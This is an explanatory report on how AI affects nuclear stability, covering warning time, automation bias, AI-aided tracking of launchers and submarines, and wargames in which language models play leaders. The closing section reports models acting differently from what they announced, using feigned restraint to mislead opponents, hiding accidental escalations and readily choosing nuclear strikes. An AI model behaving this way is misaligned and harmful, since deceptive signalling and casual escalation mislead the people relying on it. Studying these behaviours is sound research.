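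Records of exercises could show whether faster assessment gives leaders more time to decide. If officers with new software finish their assessment four minutes sooner, but leaders deliberate no longer than before, then something else has used up those minutes. The possible saving is also limited. Officers dismissed the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 in about six minutes or less, so even an instant assessment would have saved no more than that. Software also can't shorten the time officers spend waiting for evidence, such as waiting for a missile to rise above a radar's horizon.

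### Whose process speeds up?

Suppose AI cuts assessment from five minutes to one, saving four minutes. If the rival also finds a way to attack with ten minutes less warning, the leader has six fewer minutes to decide than before. The table below shows this, assuming, as before, two minutes for detection, five for communication and ten for execution.

| Minutes left to decide | Rival's attack gives 30 minutes' warning | Rival's attack gives 20 minutes' warning |
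|---|---|---|
| **Assessment takes 5 minutes** | 8 | −2 |
| **Assessment takes 1 minute** | 12 | 2 |

The leader's time to decide has fallen from eight minutes to two, but the warning software did not cause the drop. Without it, the leader would have no time to decide, because the missiles would land before a launch order could take effect.

AI could reduce warning time mainly by shortening the preparations for an attack, which other states often notice hours or days ahead. If an air force that now plans its sorties on a 72-hour cycle could plan them in an hour, its neighbours might lose most of that notice. AI doesn't make missiles fly faster, so a rival that wanted to remove ten minutes of warning would be more likely to move its submarines closer.

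The minutes in the table matter most to a leader who must act before impact. SIPRI therefore thinks military AI is more dangerous in states that keep missiles ready to launch on warning, as Russia and the United States do. It sees less danger in France, which has no such policy, and in China and India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime.

### Racing to be faster

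The same table can describe a security dilemma. Suppose two states start in the top left-hand box, with eight minutes each, and any investment in speed improves a state's attacks as well as its warning. A state that invests gains four minutes whatever its rival does, and its rival loses ten. Both therefore invest and end up with two minutes each. If the investment had improved only their warning, each would have had twelve.

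Jervis asked whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. This is hard with software, so each state may not be able to see which kind of investment the other is making. Maven, for example, could help with both warning and strikes, and a foreign intelligence service that learned of such a system would be wise to assume it did both.

Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, described this pressure in 2016. Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) quotes him as saying that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines except where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor proved more willing to delegate such decisions. The competitor could reason the same way about the United States.

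A state may also react to speed it wrongly believes its rival has. Sethi warns in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026) that the perception alone of a large gap in AI could push the weaker side towards preemption. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race, but that belief in one could lead competitors to skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

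France, China and India have kept their missiles off high alert for decades, even though other nuclear states have not. Their restraint counts against the idea that a race is inevitable. China's interest in early warning and higher alert levels suggests that this restraint may not last, though it would be hard to show that AI caused the change.

### Could automated forces start a war by themselves?

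Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms of armed drones deployed close together during a crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, since a swarm that waits may be destroyed. One swarm's software misclassifies the glint of the sun as a rocket flame, the swarm takes evasive action or fires, and the other swarm reacts. Neither side could have tested this encounter, because neither has the other's software.

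In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs, reacting to each other, pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. This can happen if, for example, one program always charges 1 percent less than its competitor and the other always charges 25 percent more. Each round of adjustments then raises the price by about 24 percent, and a $50 book passes $23.7 million after just over 60 rounds. As with Schelling's two warning systems, the trouble comes from combining two rules that each look reasonable alone.

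In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices, which stopped after automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Scharre, writing in Foreign Policy (2018), warned of a "flash war" and pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. A stock exchange can halt trading because it has authority over all the traders, but no one has such authority over states.

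The comparison has limits, because a trading program can place orders all day while a swarm runs out of drones and ammunition. If people still control the larger weapons, a clash lasting a few seconds creates a crisis but doesn't commit leaders to a war. Much would depend on what the drones hit. Altmann and Sauer note that swarms could attack antennas and sensors, and in a crisis, American procedure treats the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a sign of missile attack. A brief clash between drones could therefore reach the president as evidence of a missile attack.

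Automatic defences against missiles and mortar shells have existed for decades without starting a war. This is some evidence against the danger, but these systems mostly fire at incoming projectiles under tight limits and seldom face a rival's automatic system. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the danger disappears if only one side has autonomous swarms. A better test would put swarms built by separate teams near each other, give one a false cue, and measure how often the exchange stops by itself.

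### Spending the saved minutes on acting sooner

In the Iran war, commanders seem to have used the time they saved to strike more targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call decision-support software a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets so quickly. But the software was meant to speed up attacks, while a president whose forces can survive an attack gains nothing by retaliating sooner. The war therefore doesn't show what a president would do with extra minutes during a missile alert.

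More worryingly, faster assessment could make risky plans feasible. A government in the top right-hand box of the table, with minus two minutes, can't launch under attack, so it has to protect its forces some other way. If AI raises that to plus two minutes, generals can propose launching on warning for the first time. The leader then has more time than before, but less than anyone would want for a decision the government didn't previously have to make. This is an inference, and a government might sensibly decline the option.

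Horowitz describes the fear that a state might lose a conventional war so quickly that its leaders have no time to consider using nuclear weapons. To guard against this, governments might adopt launch on warning or authorise local commanders to fire them. But Horowitz notes that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, so a faster defeat might not change those plans much.

General Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that U.S. Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that people would keep authority over decisions. Faster staff work may give a leader more time to decide, unless the leader is then expected to answer sooner. Historians could check which happened by comparing when leaders received an assessment with when they gave an order. Kennedy chose a blockade in 1962 partly because, as Sethi recalls, it gave both sides time to reach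 a political settlement. Faster information would not have prevented him from making that choice.

### Do people check a confident machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make people doubt it. Horowitz links it to the Patriot air defence system, which misidentified and shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Researchers call the opposite mistake algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

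Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on AI advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI switched after about 20 percent of AI suggestions. The rate was 25 percent among people who knew a little more and 16 percent among those with the most background, so a little knowledge seems to make people rely on AI more before further knowledge makes them rely on it less.

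In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were similar in age and education. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which they followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
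| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which they rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow incorrect AI advice, even after adjusting for their better performance in practice. They were no better at accepting correct advice, but that comparison may be unreliable. Its number of trials is close to the total for all the easy rounds with AI advice, so some people counted as rejecting correct advice may already have agreed with it.

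The study doesn't prove that training caused the difference. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the armed forces as a whole.

Cadets also switched more often when they were told that an adviser had undergone extensive testing, 8.5 percent of the time compared with 4.6 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the testing is good. A missile-warning officer would also be told that the software had been extensively tested, but those tests could not have included a real nuclear attack.

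Overreliance can show up as reduced effort as well as changed answers. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight but also made less effort when the AI was confident. An officer could therefore distrust the machine and still check less carefully because of it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people make more overreliance errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Good warning software would be right for months on end, which would make people more likely to stop checking it.

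None of these experiments closely resembles a missile alert. A more useful experiment would give trained crews, some with AI and some without, a single high-confidence false alarm late in a long shift. If the crews with AI caught it as often as the others, fears of automation bias in missile warning would look exaggerated.

### When warning outruns understanding

In May 2024 China held large military exercises around Taiwan shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Other governments quickly detected the ships and aircraft but could not be sure whether China was sending a political message, trying to coerce Taiwan or preparing for something worse. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), uses the exercises to argue that warning often arrives before anyone understands what it means. AI did not cause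 the gap between warning and understanding in this case, but it could widen that gap by speeding up detection more than interpretation.

SIPRI makes a similar distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land is a puzzle, because the missile follows physical laws and more data improves the prediction. A leader's intentions are a mystery, and more data about ships may not reveal them, since the leader may not have decided yet.

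Governments can respond to a warning before they understand it. They can raise alert levels, send more surveillance aircraft or consult allies, and each of these may be reasonable. But the other side can see many of these steps. RSIS points out that extra surveillance can look like a search for targets, and talks with allies can look like building a coalition. Leaders may then have to interpret a reaction to their own precautions. With slower warning, some exercises would have ended before anyone reacted to them.

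This argument depends on interpretation staying slow. Researchers could test that by giving AI systems the early reports from past crises, with the outcomes removed, and asking what each government intended. They would need crises that the systems had not already read about. If AI could reliably tell exercises from real preparations within minutes, leaders would understand warnings sooner as well as receive them sooner, and much of the worry would go away.

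### Why missile warning is hard for machine learning

Satellites record many test launches and space launches, so software can learn what a rocket looks like. It's much harder for software to learn what a nuclear missile attack looks like, because nobody has recorded one. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train their software on simulations, which depend on somebody's assumptions about how a war would start. Software trained on massive attacks might have dismissed the false warning of five missiles that Petrov received, but it might also dismiss a real attack that began with a single warhead meant to blind the radars.

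Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of such software. If an attack occurred in one watch out of 10,000, a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99 percent of the time.

A clean record is also less reassuring than it sounds. Software that averages one false alarm every three years and four months would still have about a 5 percent chance of running for ten years without one, so ten clean years can't confidently rule out that rate. Most of those years would also be peaceful. Messmer warns that crisis data differs from peacetime data, so software could misread events just when leaders were most inclined to believe it. She adds that it can be hard to work out why a neural network reached its answer, and an officer with a few minutes has little chance of doing so.

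Deception makes the problem worse. Clouds resemble missiles only by accident, but an enemy who learned which features the software relied on could deliberately hide or imitate them. Horowitz mentions that a third party might do this, perhaps to set two other states against each other.

Two programs trained on the same simulated attacks may share blind spots, which would make the second a poor check on the first. An officer who has come to rely on the first program is also a poor check on it.

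Armed forces could learn a good deal by running new warning software alongside existing crews for years without showing the crews its output. They could test it on records of past false alarms and on real launches that its developers had not seen. If it outperformed the crews on both, that would be strong evidence that the pessimists are wrong about false alarms, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about recognising an attack.

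### Who gains time, and who loses it

Faster warning gives leaders more time if it shortens their assessment of a threat by more than rivals shorten the notice of an attack, and if leaders don't then set themselves an earlier deadline. The extra time is useful only if people use some of it for checks that don't depend on the warning software. Leaders are more likely to end up with less time to decide where rivals can use the same technology to attack faster, or where officers simply approve the system's output.

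Horowitz thinks that whether faster warning gives leaders more time depends mainly on how confident their state is in its second-strike capability. A confident government has little reason to take risks with AI, while one that fears losing its missiles may be tempted to automate more and wait less before acting. He would be wrong if secure states automated their warning systems as recklessly as insecure ones.

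If he is right, the governments that could use AI warning most safely need it least, because they could have waited anyway. Four extra minutes would matter much more to governments with vulnerable missiles, but they are also the most likely to launch on the basis of the software's assessment. The United States partly fits both descriptions, because its submarines could survive an attack but it keeps the option of firing its silo-based missiles before they are hit. A faster assessment is of little use to a president unless they might use that option, and they would then be relying heavily on the assessment being right.

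## Could AI-aided tracking of nuclear forces make a first strike tempting?

A satellite that can warn of missile launchers leaving their base can also help an enemy hunt them. Faster warning changes how long leaders have to decide. If better tracking also lets an enemy find a state's missiles and submarines, that state may lose its second-strike capability by waiting, which gives both sides more reason to strike first.

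### What a disarming strike requires

The hardest targets on land are mobile launchers, heavy trucks that can carry a missile away from their base and fire it. An attacker must complete several steps to destroy one.

| Step | What the attacker needs | Where AI could help | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Images or signals from everywhere the launcher might be | Searching more data than analysts could | Hide, or stay silent on the radio |
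| Identify | A way to tell launchers from other trucks | Classifying vehicles | Use decoys and disguises |
| Track | Frequent sightings until the strike | Linking sightings from different sensors | Jam radars, or move when no satellite is overhead |
| Strike | A weapon that arrives before the launcher has gone far | Planning the attack faster | Keep moving |
| Confirm | Evidence of what the strike destroyed | Comparing images from before and after | Leave wrecked decoys to confuse the count |

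If each of the four steps from finding a target to striking it works 95 percent of the time, the attack destroys only 81 percent of its targets. To destroy 95 percent, each step would have to work almost 99 percent of the time. An attacker that confirms a target has survived can strike it again, but the surviving crew may have fired by then.

AI could shorten the delay between sighting a launcher and firing at it. If a launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour just after a satellite loses sight of it, the area where it could be grows with the square of the elapsed time. The figures below assume that the launcher can drive in any direction and that a warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres.

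| Attacker's missile | Minutes from sighting to firing | Minutes of flight | Area to cover | Warheads needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 10 | 30 | 2,230 km² | 29 |
| Land-based | 1 | 30 | 1,340 km² | 18 |
| Submarine | 10 | 10 | 560 km² | 8 |
| Submarine | 1 | 10 | 170 km² | 3 |

Saving nine minutes helps most when the weapon's flight time is short. A launcher that has to stay on roads would be easier to hit than one that can leave them. An attacker that could keep the launcher in view and steer a weapon in flight might need only one weapon to hit it.

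### How many launchers would survive?

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. On average, five would survive, and if each strike succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The attacker would need a 99.3 percent chance of destroying each launcher to have even odds of destroying all 100.

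The strikes probably wouldn't succeed or fail independently, because the same sensors and software would guide them all. A disguise that hid one launcher from the software could hide a hundred. An average of five launchers survive in every row of the next table, but in the second and third rows the whole tracking system performs badly one day in ten.

| | Chance of destroying each launcher on a good day | On a bad day | Chance that none survives | Chance that more than ten survive |
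|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent failures** | 95% | 95% | 0.6% | 1% |
| **Partly shared failures** | 99% | 59% | 33% | 10% |
| **Completely shared failures** | 100% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

In the bottom row, where failures are shared, a leader has a 90 percent chance of escaping retaliation and a 10 percent chance of facing about 50 surviving launchers. A leader told only that each launcher has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed can't tell which row applies.

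Planners could also get the 95 percent figure by testing the system only on good days. If a bad day then left half the launchers intact, the true average would be 9.5 survivors instead of five, and the chance of destroying them all would stay below 1 percent. Peter Hayes argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) that the methods American commanders use to estimate reliability may give them false confidence that nuclear strikes would go as planned.

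### Have nuclear forces become easier to destroy?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists three traditional protections: hardening weapons against blast, concealing them, and having many of them. Arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, and Lieber and Press think more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective and better sensors have made concealment less effective.

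Lieber and Press estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two in 2017. AI had little to do with this change, since the locations of silos are already known. It matters more for finding hidden forces, where Lieber and Press were more cautious. They noted that American forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991 and have since gained better radars, drones and data processing, but they accepted that finding mobile forces was still a major challenge.

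Even an imperfect first strike could tempt a leader who expects to be attacked. A chapter in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, reports that optimists often think even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack. Their view is convincing in peacetime, when a disarming strike would have to be nearly perfect because no gain would justify being hit by even five surviving nuclear missiles. But if a leader believes the enemy is about to launch all 100 of its missiles, being hit by five would look like the better outcome, so the advantage of striking first would be very large.

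More accurate weapons could also make a strike on silos look less terrible. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that guidance accurate to a few metres would let an attacker use warheads a thousandth as powerful. An attack on American silos might then kill 10,000 to 40,000 people instead of 1 to 7 million. That accuracy depends on quantum navigation sensors small enough to fit on missiles, which don't exist yet. The attacker would also need large warheads for bomber bases and command posts, so a full attack would still kill several million people.

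Recent technical work mostly supports the critics of Lieber and Press. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of articles on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, and concludes that American prospects of limiting the damage from a major nuclear war are "poor and declining".

### Finding missiles on land

Camera satellites need daylight and reasonably clear skies, which they have over land about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four would have been visible at once less than 1 percent of the time, which is a serious problem for an attacker that wants to destroy everything in one strike.

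Radar works at night and through cloud, but it is expensive. For *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated fleets of radar satellites hunting mobile launchers. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. The defender could use cheap countermeasures that were often already available.

Falling satellite prices could make that estimate obsolete, but so far the saving for the same search rate is modest. The Finnish company ICEYE has built radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, whereas the large ones that the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007 would have cost about $1 billion each. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a small radar searches the ground roughly a hundred times more slowly, and a hundred small satellites would cost $500 million to $1 billion.

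A large fleet would also shorten the gaps between satellite passes, which launcher crews depend on. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, a plan for research on this problem, explains that a defender moves its launchers only when no sensor is watching, so the attacker becomes steadily less sure where they are. Fetter and Sankaran project that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the ground persistently, but the attacker would still have to work out which vehicles were launchers.

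If there were about a million other vehicles for each launcher, software that mistook only 0.01 percent of them for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. If intelligence officers could narrow the search to areas with only 10,000 other vehicles per launcher, the same software would produce about one false target for every real one. Knowing where launcher crews usually drive may help as much as better software.

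Defenders can also remove the differences that software looks for. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Hundreds of thousands of similar lorries used Soviet roads, and no classifier could have picked out the launchers from their appearance alone.

Software can be badly wrong without showing it. The US Air Force trained an experimental targeting program on views of a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since that test in 2021, but a defender can keep its best countermeasures secret until a war, so the attacker's software may never have encountered them. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused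 the American Patriot defence system, and engineers had to make 11 software changes before it worked. A nuclear first strike would fail before the attacker could make that many corrections.

### Finding submarines

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran consider a hypothetical magnetic sensor that could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away. Ordinary sensors have a range of a few hundred metres against a submarine with little residual magnetism. A drone carrying the hypothetical sensor at 120 kilometres an hour would search a strip 10 kilometres wide, or about 28,800 square kilometres a day. Searching the whole patrol area once a day would take about 10,000 drones in the air at all times, roughly the number of airliners flying at any moment. Even then, a submarine moving at a quiet 5 knots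 could travel 220 kilometres between searches.

Radar satellites would not solve this problem. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years. AI can combine data from many sensors, but any algorithm can extract only so much from faint sounds amid ocean noise, jamming and decoys. Submarines have also become so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other.

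Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War, long before modern AI, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. An attack submarine can avoid searching the ocean for its target by following it from port. But the United States had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and it would need them for many other tasks in a war. Russia and China also keep their missile submarines in "bastions", home waters that their ships, aircraft and mines can protect. Stefanick thinks new sensors and underwater drones will help the defender more, because they are easier to install and maintain close to home.

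China's submarine fleet has been the weakest of the three. In *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, Wu (2011) judged the Type 094 submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* (2025) argues that Chinese submarines, though improving, are not about to become as quiet as American ones.

### When fear is enough

Governments keep their tracking abilities secret, because an enemy that knew about them would change its habits. The defender therefore has to guess how many of its launchers would survive a first strike. Suppose it has 100 launchers and the attacker could destroy 80 of them, leaving 20. If the defender believed the attacker could destroy 99, it would expect to keep only one, and it might act as though it had no second-strike capability.

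Some Chinese strategists fear that AI-aided tracking could make a first strike tempting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reports that they agree with Western scholars who think the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike. SIPRI thinks China is probably building up its nuclear forces partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous.

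A government that fears for its forces has several ways to protect them, and each creates a new danger in a crisis:

- It can **disperse** its launchers, bombers and submarines. This makes them harder to destroy, but enemy satellites may see them leaving and mistake this for preparation for an attack. Fetter and Sankaran add that an enemy that expects war has a reason to strike before the dispersal is complete.
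- It can **delegate launch authority** to local commanders, so that destroying the capital would not prevent retaliation. More people could then start a nuclear war by mistake.
- It can **plan to launch under attack**, which leaves its leaders only minutes to check a warning.

A larger arsenal is safer in a crisis than any of these options, since 200 launchers would leave twice as many intact after an attack as 100 would. But it takes years to build, and rivals may respond with more weapons of their own.

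An attacker can also misjudge its own abilities. If its software reported a 90 percent success rate when the true rate was 25 percent, its leaders might expect 10 of 100 launchers to survive a strike when 75 would. A crisis would be especially dangerous if both the attacker and the defender believed exaggerated claims about the software.

### Attacks on shared sensors and missiles

Leaders can also fear for their nuclear forces when nobody is trying to destroy them. In 2018, the nuclear policy specialist James Acton drew attention to entanglement, the use of some of the same sensors, command systems and missiles for both conventional and nuclear war. An attack meant only to win a conventional war may then look like the start of a nuclear strike. Acton also argues in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that changes in technology and doctrine are making deterrence more precarious,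 even between rivals whose relations are not especially bad.

A war over Taiwan could create this problem for both sides. American satellites that detect nuclear launches also help defend against shorter-range conventional missiles. If China attacked the satellites to get its conventional missiles through, American leaders might think it was blinding them before a nuclear attack. China also has regional missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. If the United States destroyed those missiles to protect its ships and bases, Chinese leaders might think it had begun a strike on their nuclear forces.

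AI could make such mistakes more likely by speeding up a conventional campaign. Software that recognises a launcher from above can't detect whether the missile inside carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If American forces struck Chinese targets at the pace they reached on the first day of the Iran war, they could destroy many dual-use missiles before either government had time to explain or ask what was happening.

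Entanglement doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not use them in response. This is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia had little reason to think the attack on its radar was preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia might interpret an American attack on the same radar very differently.

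Computer networks have the same problem, because spying and sabotage can begin the same way. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system can't easily tell whether the intruder wants to read messages or block them. Surviving missiles are useless if no order can reach them. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that many strategists overlook this when they treat a secure second strike as easy to obtain.

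New technology could also reduce these dangers. The United States has traditionally relied on a few large satellites for warning and nuclear communications, and an enemy could destroy them with a few weapons. Hundreds of small satellites in low orbits would be much harder to disable. Losing one or two would matter less, so American leaders would have less reason to see an attack on them as the start of a nuclear war.

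### Whose forces are most exposed?

If the attacker again has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, a small force is far more likely than a large one to lose every launcher.

| Mobile launchers | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 20 | 1 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% |

The United States is probably the least exposed, because its submarines are quiet and patrol the open ocean. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?*, a 2019 report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated that about 990 to 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian attack, and that about 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American attack. Both arsenals have changed since, but even 450 warheads are enough to destroy a country's major cities many times over. Britain and France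 have much smaller arsenals but keep missile submarines at sea, so they share some of the American advantage.

China lies somewhere in between. Its submarines have been easier to find than American ones, and its leaders have to plan against the United States, the country best able to track nuclear forces. But China's growing arsenal gives an attacker more to destroy.

SIPRI expects the forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea to be more exposed because they are smaller and less varied. The risk to them also depends on which adversary is looking for them. North Korea faces the United States, which has satellites, drones and accurate missiles. India, Pakistan's main rival, has far fewer satellites than the United States but is much closer to its target. If Indian forces could fire within a minute of sighting a Pakistani launcher and their missile took seven minutes to arrive, the launcher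 could travel only about 5 kilometres before impact.

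## What do simulated crises with AI show?

An officer with one minute to decide whether to fire at a launcher might well rely on software for advice. Nobody has seen what AI would recommend in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have tested it in simulated ones. They mostly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to play national leaders or advise them. Other researchers have used games and surveys to study how people react to automated forces and automated threats.

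### Early games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) put five off-the-shelf language models into a wargame among fictional nations. All five escalated to some degree, and it was hard to predict when. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of the explanations they gave were based on deterrence or the advantages of striking first.

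In the same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth's team wrote more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The models in both studies are now old, but few later studies have compared models with people.

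### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran the most detailed of the newer experiments. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The players led two invented superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads, and the other had a larger army.

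On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on the enemy's capital and population. Payne scored each option between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

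| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nuclear alerts or threats (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least a limited nuclear strike (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat to destroy cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These figures attracted alarmed headlines, particularly Payne's finding that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. That number may be slightly too high, because he counted every action that scored 450 or more, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats a model could make without having fired anything. Even so, the models clearly treated limited nuclear strikes as an ordinary way to apply pressure.

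Nuclear strikes rarely made the other side de-escalate. Payne found 28 turns on which a model acted at 450 or above and its opponent could respond, and the opponent de-escalated after four of them.

The models also differed in how reliably they did what they announced. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. When they were higher, it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, whatever the stakes.

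Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. That side could say so publicly, as India eventually did after its missile landed in Pakistan, but models sometimes saw an advantage in staying quiet. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now see it as willing to escalate unpredictably.

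### What happened when there was a deadline?

In nine games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other 12, Payne gave them a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, after which the side with more territory would win. The deadline seemed to change GPT-5.2's play sharply. Its median peak score rose from 175, the level of moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one. Claude's record worsened from six wins in six games without a deadline to two in six with one, although its typical peak score stayed at about 850.

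GPT-5.2's restraint in the early turns seems to have misled its opponents. In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was close to winning outright on turn 11. Claude had concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening and expected at most a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game.

In another game, GPT-5.2 fell behind and on turn 19 of 20 chose several nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. A simulated accident then raised the action by three steps, to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level only one other time, when an accident raised its choice by one step from a final nuclear warning. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

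If we use the choices GPT-5.2 made in those two games, before accidents changed them, its median peak under a deadline falls from 900 to about 790. That is still more than four times its median peak without a deadline, so accidents don't explain the increase.

GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, all in games with deadlines. If its wins had fallen at random, this would have happened only about 3 percent of the time, so chance is a less likely explanation than the small number of games might suggest. But its mix of opponents also differed between the two conditions. Three of its four games without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest player overall, while five of its eight games with one were against Gemini, the weakest. The change in its record against Claude, from three losses without a deadline to three wins with one, is therefore more informative than the change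 in its overall win rate.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, as Payne warns in a footnote.

| Scenario | Deadline | What Payne told the players |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | Allies will defect if you look weak. |
| Power transition (two versions) | None | A rising state is challenging a declining one. |
| Standoff | 12 turns | Losing this territory would be a major defeat. |
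| Resource race | 15 turns | Whoever holds more territory at the end gets all the minerals. |
| First strike | 15 turns | The enemy is about to attack, and whoever strikes first will probably survive. |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat would mean the end of your government, so consider every option. |

GPT-5.2 may have become more aggressive because of the deadline, because its country's survival was at stake, or because Payne had encouraged it to consider every option. The resource race gives some support to the deadline explanation, since GPT-5.2 won both of its resource games and crossed the threshold for nuclear strikes in each, even though nobody's survival was at risk. Payne also reports that in earlier rounds, where he didn't enforce a deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even after he told it that survival required striking first. These comparisons suggest that the deadline mattered,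 but to isolate its effect he would have to play each scenario many times with and without one.

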